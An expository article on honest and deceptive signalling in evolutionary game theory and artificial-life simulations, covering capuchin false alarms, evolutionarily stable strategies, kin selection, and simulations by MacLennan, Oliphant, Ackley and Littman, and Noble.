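# Honest and Deceptive Signalling in Simulated Evolution

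## How a signalling game and a simulated population work

Biologists who study animal signalling ask how calls, colours, scents and displays influence other animals, and why those animals keep responding. Much of their theory consists of mathematical games, which are simplified encounters in which each party's payoff depends on what the other does. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also run these games on computers, with populations of artificial animals that play, reproduce and mutate for hundreds of generations. Researchers mostly use these games to try to explain why signals are as reliable as they are, even though senders could often do better by misleading.

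Tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, give a call known as the "hiccup" when they see a snake or a wild cat, and monkeys that hear it look around or run higher into the trees. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, hung platforms of banana pieces from branches and recorded which monkeys in one troop called when no predator was about. Over 499 observation periods he counted 25 alarms that nothing in the surroundings explained. Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of them, which makes sense if the calls are a way of getting food, since dominant monkeys can push others off the platform. Ten of the 25 alarms sent at least one neighbour running, and in seven of those ten the caller probably ate more as a result.

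So a false alarm sometimes benefits the caller. Wheeler suggests that the others still listen because a monkey that falls for a false alarm loses a little fruit, while one that ignores a real alarm may die. That is plausible for alarm calls, but it doesn't explain how many false calls listeners will tolerate, or why any caller gives true ones.

### Signals, cues and honesty

Biologists use "signal" in a narrow sense. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, adopts John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition of a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of others, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the response evolved too. A cue also provides information, but it did not evolve to inform anyone. In Smaldino's example, a wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*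 gives a push as an example of coercion, because a push moves another animal that did not evolve to be moved by pushes.

The sender knows a fact, called the hidden state, and may signal. The receiver acts without knowing that fact. The hidden state can be about the surroundings (a snake in the grass) or about the sender itself (its health, or whether it is ovulating).

An honest signal is one that matches the hidden state often enough for receivers to gain, on average, by responding to it. The definition leaves room for some false signals. Functional deception is misleading signalling that persists because it benefits the sender. It requires no intention and no belief about what others think, and Wheeler is careful to say that his data do not show either. (Biologists have rival definitions of deception, some of them stricter.)

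### Where interests conflict

Whether a signal's sender and receiver have the same interests depends on how the signal affects each one's fitness, roughly its expected number of surviving offspring. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, sorts the cases on a plane adapted from the biologist William Hamilton. The horizontal axis is the effect of successful communication on the sender's fitness, and the vertical axis is the effect on the receiver's.

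The upper right quadrant is mutualism, where sender and receiver both gain, as when a hunter calls a companion to help bring down prey too large for one. The upper left is altruism, where the sender loses and the receiver gains, as when an animal announces a small food find and then has to share it. The lower right is selfishness, where the sender gains at the receiver's expense, as in the capuchins' false alarms. The lower left is spite, where both lose.

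Interests conflict in the altruism and selfishness quadrants, where selection favours one animal taking part in communication and the other staying out. Spite involves no conflict in this sense, because selection works against communication for both animals. The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins expected conflicting interests to produce an arms race in which senders become pushier and receivers warier.

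The same type of signal can help or harm a listener. A listener benefits from responding to a true hiccup call but loses fruit by responding to a false one. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) found at best minimal acoustic differences between the two. A listener has little besides context to tell them apart, so selection on its response depends on the average outcome across true and false calls.

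### A two-state game and the evolutionarily stable strategy

Noble's simplest game has one hidden state, which is high or low with equal probability. A high state could mean, for example, that food is present. The sender sees the state and either signals, at cost Cₛ, or stays silent. The receiver knows only whether the sender signalled, and either responds, at cost Cᵣ, or does nothing. If the state is high and the receiver responds, the sender gains Pₛ and the receiver gains Pᵣ. Otherwise, neither gains anything.

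A sender's plan specifies whether to signal in each of the two states, and a receiver's plan specifies how to respond to a signal and to silence. Each player has four possible plans, which gives 16 combinations. *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games* (Hurd, 1995) analyses a close relative of this game and counts only four of the 16 as communication, those in which the sender acts differently in the two states and the receiver responds differently to the two acts.

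The usual test of whether a strategy can last is whether it is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), meaning that no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses it. Let E(A, B) be the payoff to a player using A against a player using B. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

Under the honest strategy, an animal signals only when the state is high and responds only to signals. Each animal is the sender half the time and the state is high half the time, so its average payoff per encounter is (Pₛ − Cₛ + Pᵣ − Cᵣ)/4. A mutant that never signals saves Cₛ but forfeits Pₛ, so it fails if Pₛ > Cₛ. A mutant that signals in both states loses Cₛ in the low state and gains nothing, so it fails if Cₛ > 0. A receiver that ignores signals does worse if Pᵣ > Cᵣ, and one that also responds to silence loses Cᵣ for no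 benefit whenever the state is low. Honesty is therefore an ESS when Pₛ > Cₛ > 0 and Pᵣ > Cᵣ > 0, which puts the game in the mutualism quadrant.

### Separating, pooling and hybrid equilibria

In Noble's game the sender doesn't care what the receiver does in the low state, so a false signal earns it nothing. The capuchins clearly do care. A version closer to their case, with payoffs that make the arithmetic easy, looks like this:

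| Hidden state | Listener flees | Listener stays |
|---|---|---|
| Predator (1 occasion in 10) | caller +3, listener +4 | 0, 0 |
| No predator (9 in 10) | caller +2, listener −1 | 0, 0 |

The caller gains from a true alarm because the listener is worth keeping alive, for example as a relative or an ally. It gains from a false alarm because the listener flees and leaves the fruit. Calling also lowers the caller's payoff, whether the alarm is true or false. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Which equilibria this game has depends on how much calling lowers the payoff.

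Set the price at 2.5. A true call nets the caller 0.5 and a false call loses it 0.5, so callers call only when there is a predator and listeners flee whenever they hear a call. This is a separating equilibrium: the signal reveals the state fully. (The handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's claim that signals are reliable because they are costly, builds on cases of this kind.)

Now suppose each call reduces the caller's payoff by 1. If listeners always fled, a false call would still net the caller 1, so everyone would call all the time and a call would carry no information. There can instead be a hybrid equilibrium, in which calls partly reveal the state. Suppose that over 100 occasions, callers give all 10 true alarms and add 40 false ones, so four calls in five are false. A listener that fled every time would gain 10 × 4 and lose 40 × 1. Since it breaks even, it does equally well by fleeing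 from only half the calls. A false call then earns the caller 0.5 × 2, which equals the 1 it loses by calling, while a true call still yields a net gain.

Whatever the signal cost, there is also a pooling equilibrium, in which senders do the same thing in both states, so the signal carries no information. In this case nobody calls, and listeners would ignore a call. Listeners stay put because fleeing without information loses more than it gains, and a lone caller would bear the signal cost without any benefit.

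In general, a listener should flee if the chance that a call is true exceeds L/(G + L), where G is what it gains by fleeing from a real predator and L is what it loses by fleeing from nothing. Here the threshold is one in five. With a gain of 99 and a loss of 1, it would be one in a hundred. Wheeler cites studies of birds in which listeners regularly reacted even though false alarms outnumbered real ones.

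A hybrid equilibrium doesn't meet the strict ESS condition, because fleeing and staying give listeners the same payoff. A small increase in the share of listeners who flee therefore brings no immediate penalty, and the proportions can drift.

### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

Kinship changes the payoffs, because an animal passes on its genes both by reproducing and by helping relatives who carry copies of them. Inclusive fitness counts both, weighting each effect on a relative by relatedness, r, which is how much more likely than average two individuals are to share genes (1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings). Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if r × B > C, where B is the fitness the relative gains and C is the fitness the helper loses.

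Suppose an alarm call reduces a ground squirrel's expected offspring by 0.2 and increases a listener's by 0.6. Calling spreads if the listener is a full sister, because r × B is 0.3, which exceeds 0.2, but not if she is a half-sister, because r × B is then only 0.15. On Noble's plane, the call falls in the altruism quadrant, at −0.2 for the sender and +0.6 for the receiver. Counting inclusive fitness for full sisters moves it to +0.1 and +0.5, which is mutualism. Field evidence is consistent with this effect of kinship. Noble cites Paul Sherman's 1977 study of Belding's ground squirrels, in which the callers were most often females living among relatives.

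### Evolving the strategies in a computer

An ESS calculation identifies states where a population would stay, but it doesn't show whether the population would reach one. Researchers simulate the population to find out. The most common tool is a genetic algorithm, a program that copies, mutates and selects coded strategies over many generations. Noble's genetic algorithm works as follows.

1. It codes each strategy as four binary digits: whether to signal in the low state, whether to signal in the high state, whether to respond to silence, and whether to respond to a signal. The honest strategy is 0101. The program starts with 100 individuals.
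2. In each generation it draws random pairs for 500 games, so an individual can expect to play five as sender and five as receiver.
3. It adds up each individual's payoffs and subtracts the lowest score in the population from every total.
4. It fills the next generation with copies, and an individual's chance of being a parent is proportional to its adjusted score.
5. Each digit of each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, which is mutation. A 0101 parent may leave a 0001 child that listens but never calls.
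6. After 500 generations Noble checks how closely receivers' responses track the hidden state. Receivers never see the state, so any reliable match has to come through the signals.

Chance matters in a population of 100, so he repeated every setting 25 times. *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, 2003) describes another program, by Michael Levin, in which agents try to guess one another's internal states. Each generation, offspring of the fittest third replace the other two-thirds. The program sometimes combines the codes of two parents (crossover), which made evolution faster than mutation alone.

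Replicator dynamics tracks the share of the population that uses each strategy instead of simulating individuals. If xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ its average payoff and f the average payoff over the whole population, the share changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f). If a tenth of the population uses a strategy with a payoff of 1.2, and the average is 1.0, its share grows at a rate of 0.02. The equation assumes an essentially infinite population and leaves out chance. In its basic form it also leaves out mutation, so a strategy that starts at zero stays there.

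Reinforcement learning needs no births or deaths. One sender and one receiver play repeatedly, and each keeps a weight for every act it could take in each situation and chooses acts in proportion to their weights. A sender that sees a predator might start with weight 1 on calling and 1 on silence. If it calls and earns a payoff of 1, the weight on calling becomes 2, and it calls with probability 2/3 the next time it sees a predator. Smaldino treats this learning as a form of selection too, so signals can evolve without a change in genes.

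### Why a population may never start signalling

A population may never reach an honest ESS even when one exists. Noble ran his genetic algorithm from two starting points, one with everyone honest and one in which nobody had signalled for 100 generations while receivers were free to evolve. With both costs at 1, honest populations stayed honest wherever both payoffs exceeded the costs. From the silent start, communication developed when Pᵣ was 2 and Pₛ was above 1, but failed when Pᵣ was higher. Receivers who respond to everything lose 1 each time and gain Pᵣ half the time, so when Pᵣ is above 2 they come out ahead without any information. Senders then get Pₛ whether or not they signal, so they have no reason to. Noble calls this receiver strategy "blind optimism". Its success depends on how common the high state is. If high states came up one time in ten, Pᵣ would have to exceed 10.

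Replicator dynamics can get stuck in similar ways even when sender and receiver have identical interests. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) studies a game from the philosopher David Lewis in which both players score 1 if the receiver's act fits the state and 0 otherwise. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix ends in perfect signalling. If one state is likelier, some mixes end with receivers always choosing the act that suits the more common state. Mutation can prevent this, but only if receivers mutate fast enough relative to senders. With three or more states, some mixes end in partial pooling, where some signals are unambiguous and others are not.

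These models still give the agents a signal to use, but *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) does not. Its agents move about a grid with food on it, and each has a light it can switch on. Four numbers set how readily an agent uses its light, how much the light depends on food, how readily the agent moves, and how strongly it heads towards lights. Agents see only the lights of others with the same four numbers, which removes any incentive to mislead. When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have brought the agents more food. Lighting up over food helps an agent only if others approach lights, and approaching lights helps only if lights mark food. *How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

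Communication did emerge when either the signal or the response already existed. If agents already lit up over food, others could evolve to approach the light, which biologists call ritualization. Territorial scent marks probably began this way, with animals that urinated as they left their territory. If agents already approached lights, lighting up could evolve to exploit that response, which is called sensory manipulation. A capuchin's false hiccup similarly exploits its neighbours' existing tendency to run from hiccups.

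Starting from the action worked more often than starting from the reaction. Blythe and Scott-Phillips traced most of the difference to a side benefit of movement. An agent that moves around finds some food by accident, while a light that nobody follows brings no benefit. When they removed that advantage, the two routes no longer differed significantly.

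## The first simulations: speakers who gain and speakers who gain nothing

Blythe and Scott-Phillips gave their agents no reason to mislead. The first simulations of communication, around 1990, removed that reason more directly by rewarding both sender and receiver whenever the receiver acted correctly. When researchers stopped rewarding the sender, communication either never developed or broke down, unless some other feature of the model returned part of the benefit to the sender or its relatives.

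### When both parties score

The computer scientist Bruce MacLennan (1990), in *Synthetic Ethology*, argued that living animals in their natural surroundings are too complicated for carefully controlled experiments on communication. He proposed evolving simple artificial organisms in an artificial world and studying those instead. (Ethology is the study of animal behaviour.)

MacLennan tried this with the ethologist Gordon Burghardt in *Synthetic Ethology and the Evolution of Cooperative Communication*. Their organisms are little more than tables that list what to do in each situation. Each has a private environment that no other organism can see, and all of them share a public one. On its turn, an organism either writes a symbol in the public environment or tries to match the private state of whoever wrote last. The symbols mean nothing at the start. If the match is right, both organisms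 score. High scorers are more likely to breed and low scorers are more likely to die.

MacLennan and Burghardt ran the population for at least 5,000 breeding cycles under three conditions. In one they suppressed communication by scrambling the public environment, in another they allowed it, and in the last they also let organisms learn, so that one that guessed wrong corrected its table. Average fitness rose much faster with communication than without, and learning sped it up further. Particular symbols also came to go with particular private states. (Noble and Dave Cliff later re-ran this experiment to check it.)

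An organism in this world has nothing to gain from writing a misleading symbol, because if the guesser is wrong, neither of them scores a point. With eight possible private states, a guesser without information is right one time in eight, while a population with a shared code could be right every time.

Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer gave signallers and receivers the same shared interests without a scoring rule, in a chapter of *Artificial Life II* (1992), a conference volume edited by Christopher Langton. Their animals lived on a grid. Females could see but not move, and males could move but not see. A female that saw a male nearby could make a sound, and a male that heard it could step forward, turn or stand still. Small neural networks, coded in each animal's genes, controlled the sounds and the responses. Animals reproduced only when a male reached a female. Males that kept walking soon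 replaced those that stood still. Later the females' sounds began to steer passing males toward them, which shortened the search for both sexes. A female that sent a male the wrong way would have lost a mating herself.

Both models sit in the mutualism quadrant of Noble's plane. They show that a population can settle on a shared code that nobody designed, which was not obvious beforehand. They can't show whether honesty survives when a sender gains nothing from it. In *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, Ackley and Littman (1994) complained about earlier work that if a model rewards speakers for what their listeners do, effective communication is the same thing as fitness.

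### Oliphant takes away the sender's reward

In *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication*, Oliphant (1996) separated the two rewards and ran four simulations with a genetic algorithm. A population has Saussurean communication, which he named after the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, when everyone uses the same code, which turns each state into its own symbol and each symbol back into that state.

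The smallest case has two states, say food and predator, and two symbols, x and y. An agent's plan fixes which symbol it sends in each state and which state it infers from each symbol. Only two of the 16 possible plans are Saussurean. In one, the agent uses x for food and y for predator, both when sending and when interpreting signals, and in the other it uses the reverse.

Oliphant's first simulation rewarded agents for being both good senders and good receivers, and Saussurean communication evolved. To see why, suppose 60% of agents use one of the two codes and 40% use the other. An agent with the majority code understands, and is understood by, 60% of its partners, compared with 40% for an agent with the minority code. The majority therefore grows until everyone uses its code. Which code becomes universal depends on the starting mix and on luck.

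In the second simulation only receivers scored, and Saussurean communication failed to evolve. Oliphant considers this the more realistic case. A sender's own score no longer depends on what it sends, so nothing keeps senders on a common code. Suppose that most of them happen to use x for food. Receivers soon evolve to match, but mutation keeps producing senders that use y, and these do just as well. If mutation flips this part of the plan in 2% of births, the majority's lead over an even split shrinks by 4% per generation. It halves in about 17 generations, and as it approaches zero, receivers can learn almost nothing from the symbol.

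Senders in such a population are not exactly lying, but they share no common usage that receivers could adjust to. With two symbols, an agent that always sent the opposite of the usual symbol would be as informative as a truthful agent once receivers had adjusted to it.

Selection also works slightly against helping receivers. A genetic algorithm selects on relative scores, so a sender that informs a receiver raises a competitor's score and gains nothing itself. In a population of 100 this hardly matters, because one extra point for one competitor raises the average by a hundredth of a point. It matters much more when an agent competes with only a few others.

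Sangati (2007) re-ran Oliphant's simulations with two states and got a slightly different result when only listeners scored. Communication could appear, but it was not stable. A plausible reason is that an agent inherits its sending rule and its receiving rule together. If one family of good receivers takes over the population, its sending rule spreads too, and everyone uses the same symbols for a while, until mutation breaks the agreement.

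The same effect may explain why most of Levin's populations converged on one code in his simulations with four states and four signals. As Wagner and colleagues describe his program, fitness goes to the agent whose internal state its partner is trying to guess. Receivers therefore gain nothing by guessing well, and by the reasoning above, the receivers' rules should drift. But Levin replaced two-thirds of the population every generation, so a single family could take over quickly and bring its receiving rule with it. Wagner and colleagues compared 24 simulations in which agents only send and receive signals, and concluded that evolving populations agree on a code best when at least the sender benefits.

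### Partners who remember

Oliphant's two remedies came from research on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation can survive there if the same players meet repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did before. In his third simulation, Oliphant let agents interact several times with the same partner and base their behaviour on past interactions. Saussurean communication evolved, even though senders still scored nothing for being understood.

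In Sangati's version of the rule, for example, each pair of agents goes through 16 exchanges, and each agent has two codes. It uses the first if it understood its partner in the previous exchange and the second if it didn't. If both agents' first code is the usual one, and their second reverses the symbols they send but not how they read them, they understand each other in all 16 exchanges.

Suppose one of them is paired with an agent that always sends reversed symbols but reads symbols in the usual way. In the first exchange, the reverser understands its partner, but the partner misunderstands the reverser. The partner then switches to its second code, so the reverser misunderstands the other 15 signals. The reverser scores 1, while agents that cooperate with each other score 16. A sender therefore has a reason to make itself understood, because this affects the quality of the next signal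 it receives.

The arrangement is fragile, though. If one of two cooperating agents misreads a single signal, it sends a reversed symbol in the next exchange, its partner is misled and retaliates, and the two take turns misleading each other until the 16 exchanges are over. The same thing happens to strict tit-for-tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents also have to meet the same partners again and remember how the last exchange went, which would be hard for most animals.

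Oliphant's fourth simulation needed no memory. He arranged the population in space, so that agents bred and talked with those nearby and a sender's listeners were often its relatives. Saussurean communication then evolved through kin selection, even though senders again scored nothing.

### Groups of eight on a grid

Two years before Oliphant's paper, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman had built a much larger simulation on the same idea. They wanted to know whether communication could evolve when "speaking truthfully" brings no tangible benefit to the speaker. They therefore spread a large population over space so that individuals could be heard over roughly the same range as they bred. They write that most of the time "you'll be talking to family".

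The details that follow, including all the scores, come from the notes of Omri Tal (1998), who presented the paper to an Artificial Life seminar at Tel Aviv University. The notes are second-hand, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

The world is a 128 by 128 grid of groups, each with eight individuals, for a total of 131,072. All eight members of a group face the same arrangement of food and predators. They see only a short distance but hear and speak well, so what one individual sees is useful to the other seven.

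A genome of 550 bits specifies the wiring and starting state of each individual's brain. The program reads the genome in order and builds a neural network with 12 sensor units, 12 hidden units, 8 effector units and one unit that is always on. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The network has no built-in meaning for any sound.

A day consists of 36 independent trials of three moves each. After each trial, the program adjusts an individual's score according to the food and predators in sight, its location, and how much it tried to move. Reproduction and death follow at the end of the day. Offspring combine the genomes of two parents. Ackley and Littman left out mutation because they found it too destructive, so evolution could only recombine the genetic variation present at the start.

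Without communication, the best possible score for a day is −12, or a loss of a third of a point per trial. Any individual that regularly scores above −12 must be getting information from others. This is a neat design because it lets the experimenter detect communication without interpreting the sounds.

Tal labels each type of individual by the score it gets in a group of its own clones. The most common type among randomly generated individuals never moves and scores −696. A −56 runs to one end of its world and turns back if it sees a predator. A −12 gets the best score possible without listening. Types with higher scores, such as 26, 58 and 142, communicate.

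### Wind, festivals and parasites

When each group evolved on its own, scores stayed poor. Groups had to exchange members, and Ackley and Littman tried two ways of doing this. "Wind" picks an individual at random and blows it in a random direction, whatever its score. A "festival" brings together neighbouring groups, in a block that shifts over time, and moves newborn offspring between them. Migration at a festival depends on score, so successful individuals have more influence on who moves. Tal records these outcomes:

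| Migration rule | Seemed to settle after | Highest score reported | Fate of the communicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind only | 13,000 days | 42 | Misleading −12s nearly wiped out the 26s; average just below −12 |
| Festival every 2nd day, wind every 10th | 14,000 days | 58 | Spread farther and faster, but disruptive −12s soon crushed the 58s |
| Festivals only | about 100,000 days | 142 | Lasted |

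A −12 can beat a 26 because the label gives a type's score among its own clones, and an invader lives among other types. Suppose a −12 joins a group of seven 26s, and its sounds regularly send them towards predators, which costs each of them 50 points a day. The seven now score −24, while the invader still scores at least −12, and possibly more, since it can listen to their truthful calls. It therefore leaves more offspring than the others, and before long the whole group consists of −12s. Each member then scores −12, which is 38 points less than the communicators it replaced.

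The numbers in that example are invented, but Tal reports the mechanism, in which the −12s "discovered a way to mislead" the 26s. Ackley and Littman call such individuals "information parasites" and say they fill niches that altruistic communication creates. Their calls are functional deception, and the callers benefit by harming competitors. With only seven rivals, each is a seventh of the competition, so the pressure against helpful senders is strong, whereas it was negligible in a population of 100.

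Some of the harm may not have come from deception. Signals in this world are arbitrary, so two groups can settle on opposite codes. A migrant that signals truthfully in its old group's code will then mislead everyone in its new group. Tal raises a version of this problem in his comments on festivals, where the parents may come from groups that "speak" differently and the child may be born into either. Scores alone can't distinguish a parasite from a truthful migrant. The difference appears only over generations, in whether the misleading call spreads because of its effect on receivers.

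Communicators survived under festivals alone, most likely because of who migrates. Tal writes that under this rule a single disruptive individual generally can't enter and exterminate a high-scoring group. Wind moves individuals regardless of their scores, so it can carry a misleader from a group the misleader has already ruined to one it can still exploit. At a festival, a misleader from a ruined group has a score of about −12 and competes with individuals from groups of communicators that score far higher, so the communicators' offspring move out and the misleader's mostly don't. A parasite can still do well inside its own group, but it then has trouble spreading to others.

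The middle row of the table fits this explanation. Festival days outnumbered windy days five to one, and the communicators spread farther and faster than under wind alone. But one windy day in ten was still enough for the −12s to reach them.

Tal describes the model's main feature as a partial alignment between the group an individual talks to and the group it breeds with. He suggests that scores would stay mediocre if the two matched completely, and that good communicators could never spread their ways to other groups if the two hardly matched. This fits the failure of isolated groups at one extreme and the damage done by wind towards the other.

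Tal also notes that Ackley and Littman ran each version only once or twice, which is understandable when a simulation took weeks. With so few runs, chance could account for some of the differences between the rules, such as whether a particularly damaging parasite arose early. The comparison of 142 with 58 is therefore weak evidence about how much festivals help. The failure of communicators in both versions with wind is slightly stronger evidence, since it happened under two different rules and the mechanism makes sense. Populations in which communicators lasted still changed over time. Under festivals alone, communicators took about 5,000 days to appear and the population took some 100,000 to settle, and Ackley and Littman stress that their models have complex and subtle long-term dynamics.

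### What has to come back to the sender

These models differ a great deal in detail, but one condition covers them. A truthful signal spreads if

P + F + r × B > C

where P is what the sender gains immediately when the receiver acts correctly, F is what it gains later because the receiver treats it better, and r × B is the benefit to the receiver weighted by relatedness, as in Hamilton's rule. C is everything the sender loses, including any ground it gives up to competitors. MacLennan and Burghardt made P positive by rule, and Werner and Dyer made it positive by having both sexes need the same meeting. Oliphant's second simulation sets all three terms on the left to zero. Repeated partners supply F, and local breeding supplies r × B, which is also what Ackley and Littman relied on. Senders who "gain nothing" in these models gain nothing directly, and when their signals stay truthful, one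 of the other two terms is doing the work.

Later simulations support the role of local breeding, which matters because Ackley and Littman could do only a few runs. In *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, Reggia and colleagues (2001) varied how their program chose parents and placed offspring. Restricting both to neighbouring areas made signalling in general more likely to evolve. Calls about food were most likely when food sources were hard to find but large. This makes sense in terms of C, because a finder loses little by sharing a patch too big to eat alone.

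*Evolution of Communication with a Spatialized Genetic Algorithm* (Grim, Kokalis and colleagues, 2001) describes an even more local simulation. Individuals sit in fixed cells while food drifts past and predators wander through. Each can make one of two arbitrary sounds, which only its immediate neighbours hear, and can respond to a sound by opening its mouth or hiding. Only the hearer gains immediately from a sound, and successful strategies recombine only between neighbours. Communities of communicators can form under these conditions because the neighbours who profit from a useful sound are the ones whose strategies will mix with the sender's.

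In most of these models, signalling lowers the sender's fitness little or not at all, and the receiver's response doesn't affect it. That puts them on the vertical axis of Noble's plane, between mutualism and altruism. *Agent Based Modelling of Communication Costs*, by Čače and Bryson, uses a simple spatial model in which agents that tell others about food face more competition for it. Under some conditions, these agents still had more offspring than those that kept quiet.

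## Conflict of interest between sender and receiver

Most senders in the early simulations neither gained nor lost from the receiver's response. A capuchin whose false alarm drives rivals away from a platform of bananas, by contrast, gains food at their expense. Krebs and Dawkins argued in 1984 that such conflicts shape signals, and Noble built his game partly to test this.

### Costly persuasion and conspiratorial whispers

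Krebs and Dawkins compared animal signals to advertising and propaganda. Their argument, as Noble retells it, begins with animals that predict each other's behaviour. A dog bares its teeth before it bites, so a rival that notices the teeth can get away. Once rivals run from bared teeth, a dog too weak to attack can gain by baring them as well. Selection then favours rivals that are harder to scare, and later dogs that also growl, stare and bristle. Signals take more and more effort to produce as each side adapts to the other.

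Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to be inconspicuous where both sender and receiver gain from the response. A receiver that benefits from responding needs no persuading, so the sender gains nothing from a louder call, and selection favours the signal that takes the least effort to produce and can still be detected. They called such signals "conspiratorial whispers". A bee that directs closely related hive-mates to nectar, for example, gains nothing by exaggerating. This would also mean that biologists have a skewed sample of animal signals, because people notice loud signals, such as the roaring of stags, and miss quiet ones.

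The argument was influential, although Noble knew of no formal model of it when he took it up. It also doesn't explain why listeners would keep responding while senders exploit them. If listeners can stop, the arms race never starts.

### Two stable outcomes in one game

In Noble's two-state game, honesty is stable if each party's payoff is larger than its own cost and both costs are above zero. Suppose that calling and responding each cost 1, and that a sender gains 3 when a listener responds in the high state. The table shows an animal's total payoff over four encounters, one as sender and one as receiver in each state. Blanket responders never call and always respond, a strategy Noble calls blind optimism.

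| Receiver's payoff | Population | Each member earns | Best mutant earns | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Honest | 2.5 | 2, by calling but never responding | Yes |
| 1.5 | Blanket responders | 2.5 | 3, by never responding | No |
| 3 | Honest | 4 | 3, by responding to everything | Yes |
| 3 | Blanket responders | 4 | 3, by never responding | Yes |

Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, derives the formulas behind these scores. A blanket responder pays for two responses and benefits from one. With a receiver payoff of 1.5 it loses 0.5 overall, so an animal that never responds does better. With a payoff of 3 it gains 1, and no mutant can improve on that. (A mutant that responds only to silence does equally well, but as long as nobody calls it behaves in exactly the same way.)

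This also helps explain how communication began in Noble's silent populations where responding regardless of signal brought no net benefit. Listeners there stop responding to silence. But while nobody calls, selection doesn't act on how they would respond to a call, so mutation leaves some listeners that would respond to the first callers.

A population stuck in blanket responding has the same average fitness as an honest one under the formulas and costs in Noble (1999), although Noble writes that communication would raise it. The honest population loses 1 unit of fitness on each call, and the blanket-responding one loses 1 on each wasted response. Honesty would raise the average only if a call reduced fitness by less than a response does.

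Even in the mutualism quadrant, though, sender and receiver would prefer different outcomes. With both payoffs at 3, a sender averages 1.5 per encounter among animals that always respond and 1 among honest animals, while a receiver averages 0.5 and 1. Noble raises this problem himself. If biologists counted this difference as a conflict of interest, all the signalling in his simulations would have evolved despite a conflict. He places cases on his plane by whether both parties gain from a true call, and his simulations answer that narrower question.

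### What 121 payoff combinations produced

Noble ran his genetic algorithm for all 121 pairs of whole-number payoffs from −5 to +5. He ran each pair 25 times from an honest start and 25 times from a silent one.

Communication lasted only where both parties gained. Populations that began fully honest lost their honesty in the altruism and selfishness quadrants. Some intermittent communication occurred on the border, where responding brought no net gain or loss. In a later version of the game, moderate noise in the signal or the payoffs made little difference, while heavy noise disrupted communication and did not create it where it had been absent.

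The game makes this a mild test because a sender's payoff in the low state doesn't depend on what listeners do, so senders never have a reason to lie. Noble therefore tried a variant in which senders benefit from a response in any state, and communication broke down almost completely. Listeners either always responded or never did, depending on which was better for them on average.

The capuchin example, with a call cost of 1, had a hybrid equilibrium even though callers gain from false alarms, because a true alarm was worth more to the caller than a false one. Callers therefore had a stronger reason to call when there really was a predator. In Noble's variant the two are worth the same, so any call worth making in the high state is also worth making in the low state. Communication mostly recovered when he made signals in the low state cost five times as much, the kind of cost difference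 that the handicap principle relies on.

### Louder calls for reluctant listeners

The sender has had only one signal so far, but an arms race needs a range of them, so Noble added a loud call that carries twice the penalty of the soft one. According to his analysis, loud calls cannot last. Suppose everyone calls loudly in the high state and listeners ignore soft calls. Nobody makes a soft call, so ignoring one has no advantage, and the population can drift until many listeners would respond to it. A mutant that calls softly then gets the same response with half the penalty, and its descendants take over. The same reasoning applies however many louder signals are available.

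In this version of the simulation, each animal inherits three numbers: the cost of its signal in the low state, the cost of its signal in the high state, and a threshold. It responds to any signal that costs more than its threshold. Mutation slightly changes every number in every newborn, and 1% of the time it replaces a number with a random one.

Noble held the sender's payoff at 5 and varied the receiver's in steps of 0.1. Signal costs were highest when the receiver's payoff was about 1, which just covers the cost of responding. As the receiver's payoff rose, signal costs and thresholds fell. The honest populations started with a signal cost of 1, and after 500 generations the average cost had risen for all but the highest receiver payoffs. Because these populations moved away from the low-cost solution, a lack of time to evolve can't explain why they didn't reach it.

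This is probably because selection on listeners is weak when they have little to gain. At a receiver payoff of 1.2, a listener that misses a true call loses only 0.2, so mutations that raise response thresholds can persist. The sender still gains 5 from a response, so putting an extra 0.5 into a call is worthwhile if it wins over more than one listener in ten. At a receiver payoff of 5, a listener that misses a call loses 4, so reluctant listeners disappear quickly and nearly all listeners respond to a quiet call.

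Part of Krebs and Dawkins's prediction therefore holds. Signals do cost more when listeners have less reason to respond, and listeners with little to gain do hold out for stronger signals, which Noble calls "sales-resistance". But he found this just inside the region where both parties gain. Beyond it, listeners stopped responding, so signals could not escalate. The exception was a brief, unstable period of communication with a sender payoff of 5 and a receiver payoff of 0, where a listener lost 1 with every response.

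Noble predicts that chicks will beg more loudly to their fathers in species whose females often mate outside the pair. A male in such a species is on average less closely related to the chicks in his nest than their mother is, so he gains less by feeding them.

### When listeners can't simply stop

Krebs and Dawkins were thinking of real animals, whose responses often evolved for some other purpose. A fish that approaches anything resembling food can't easily stop doing so, even if a predator has learned to imitate food. Noble thought his basic game was an unfair test for this reason, and he tried two changes.

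In one version, he gave listeners a bonus of up to 1 for having a low threshold, as if the same senses also helped them find food. Communication then evolved in the selfishness quadrant too, where senders gain and listeners lose by each response. In the other version, he made thresholds mutate ten times more slowly than signals. Selfish communication evolved again, but only when the sender had a lot to gain. In both versions the most costly signals were the selfish ones, as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted.

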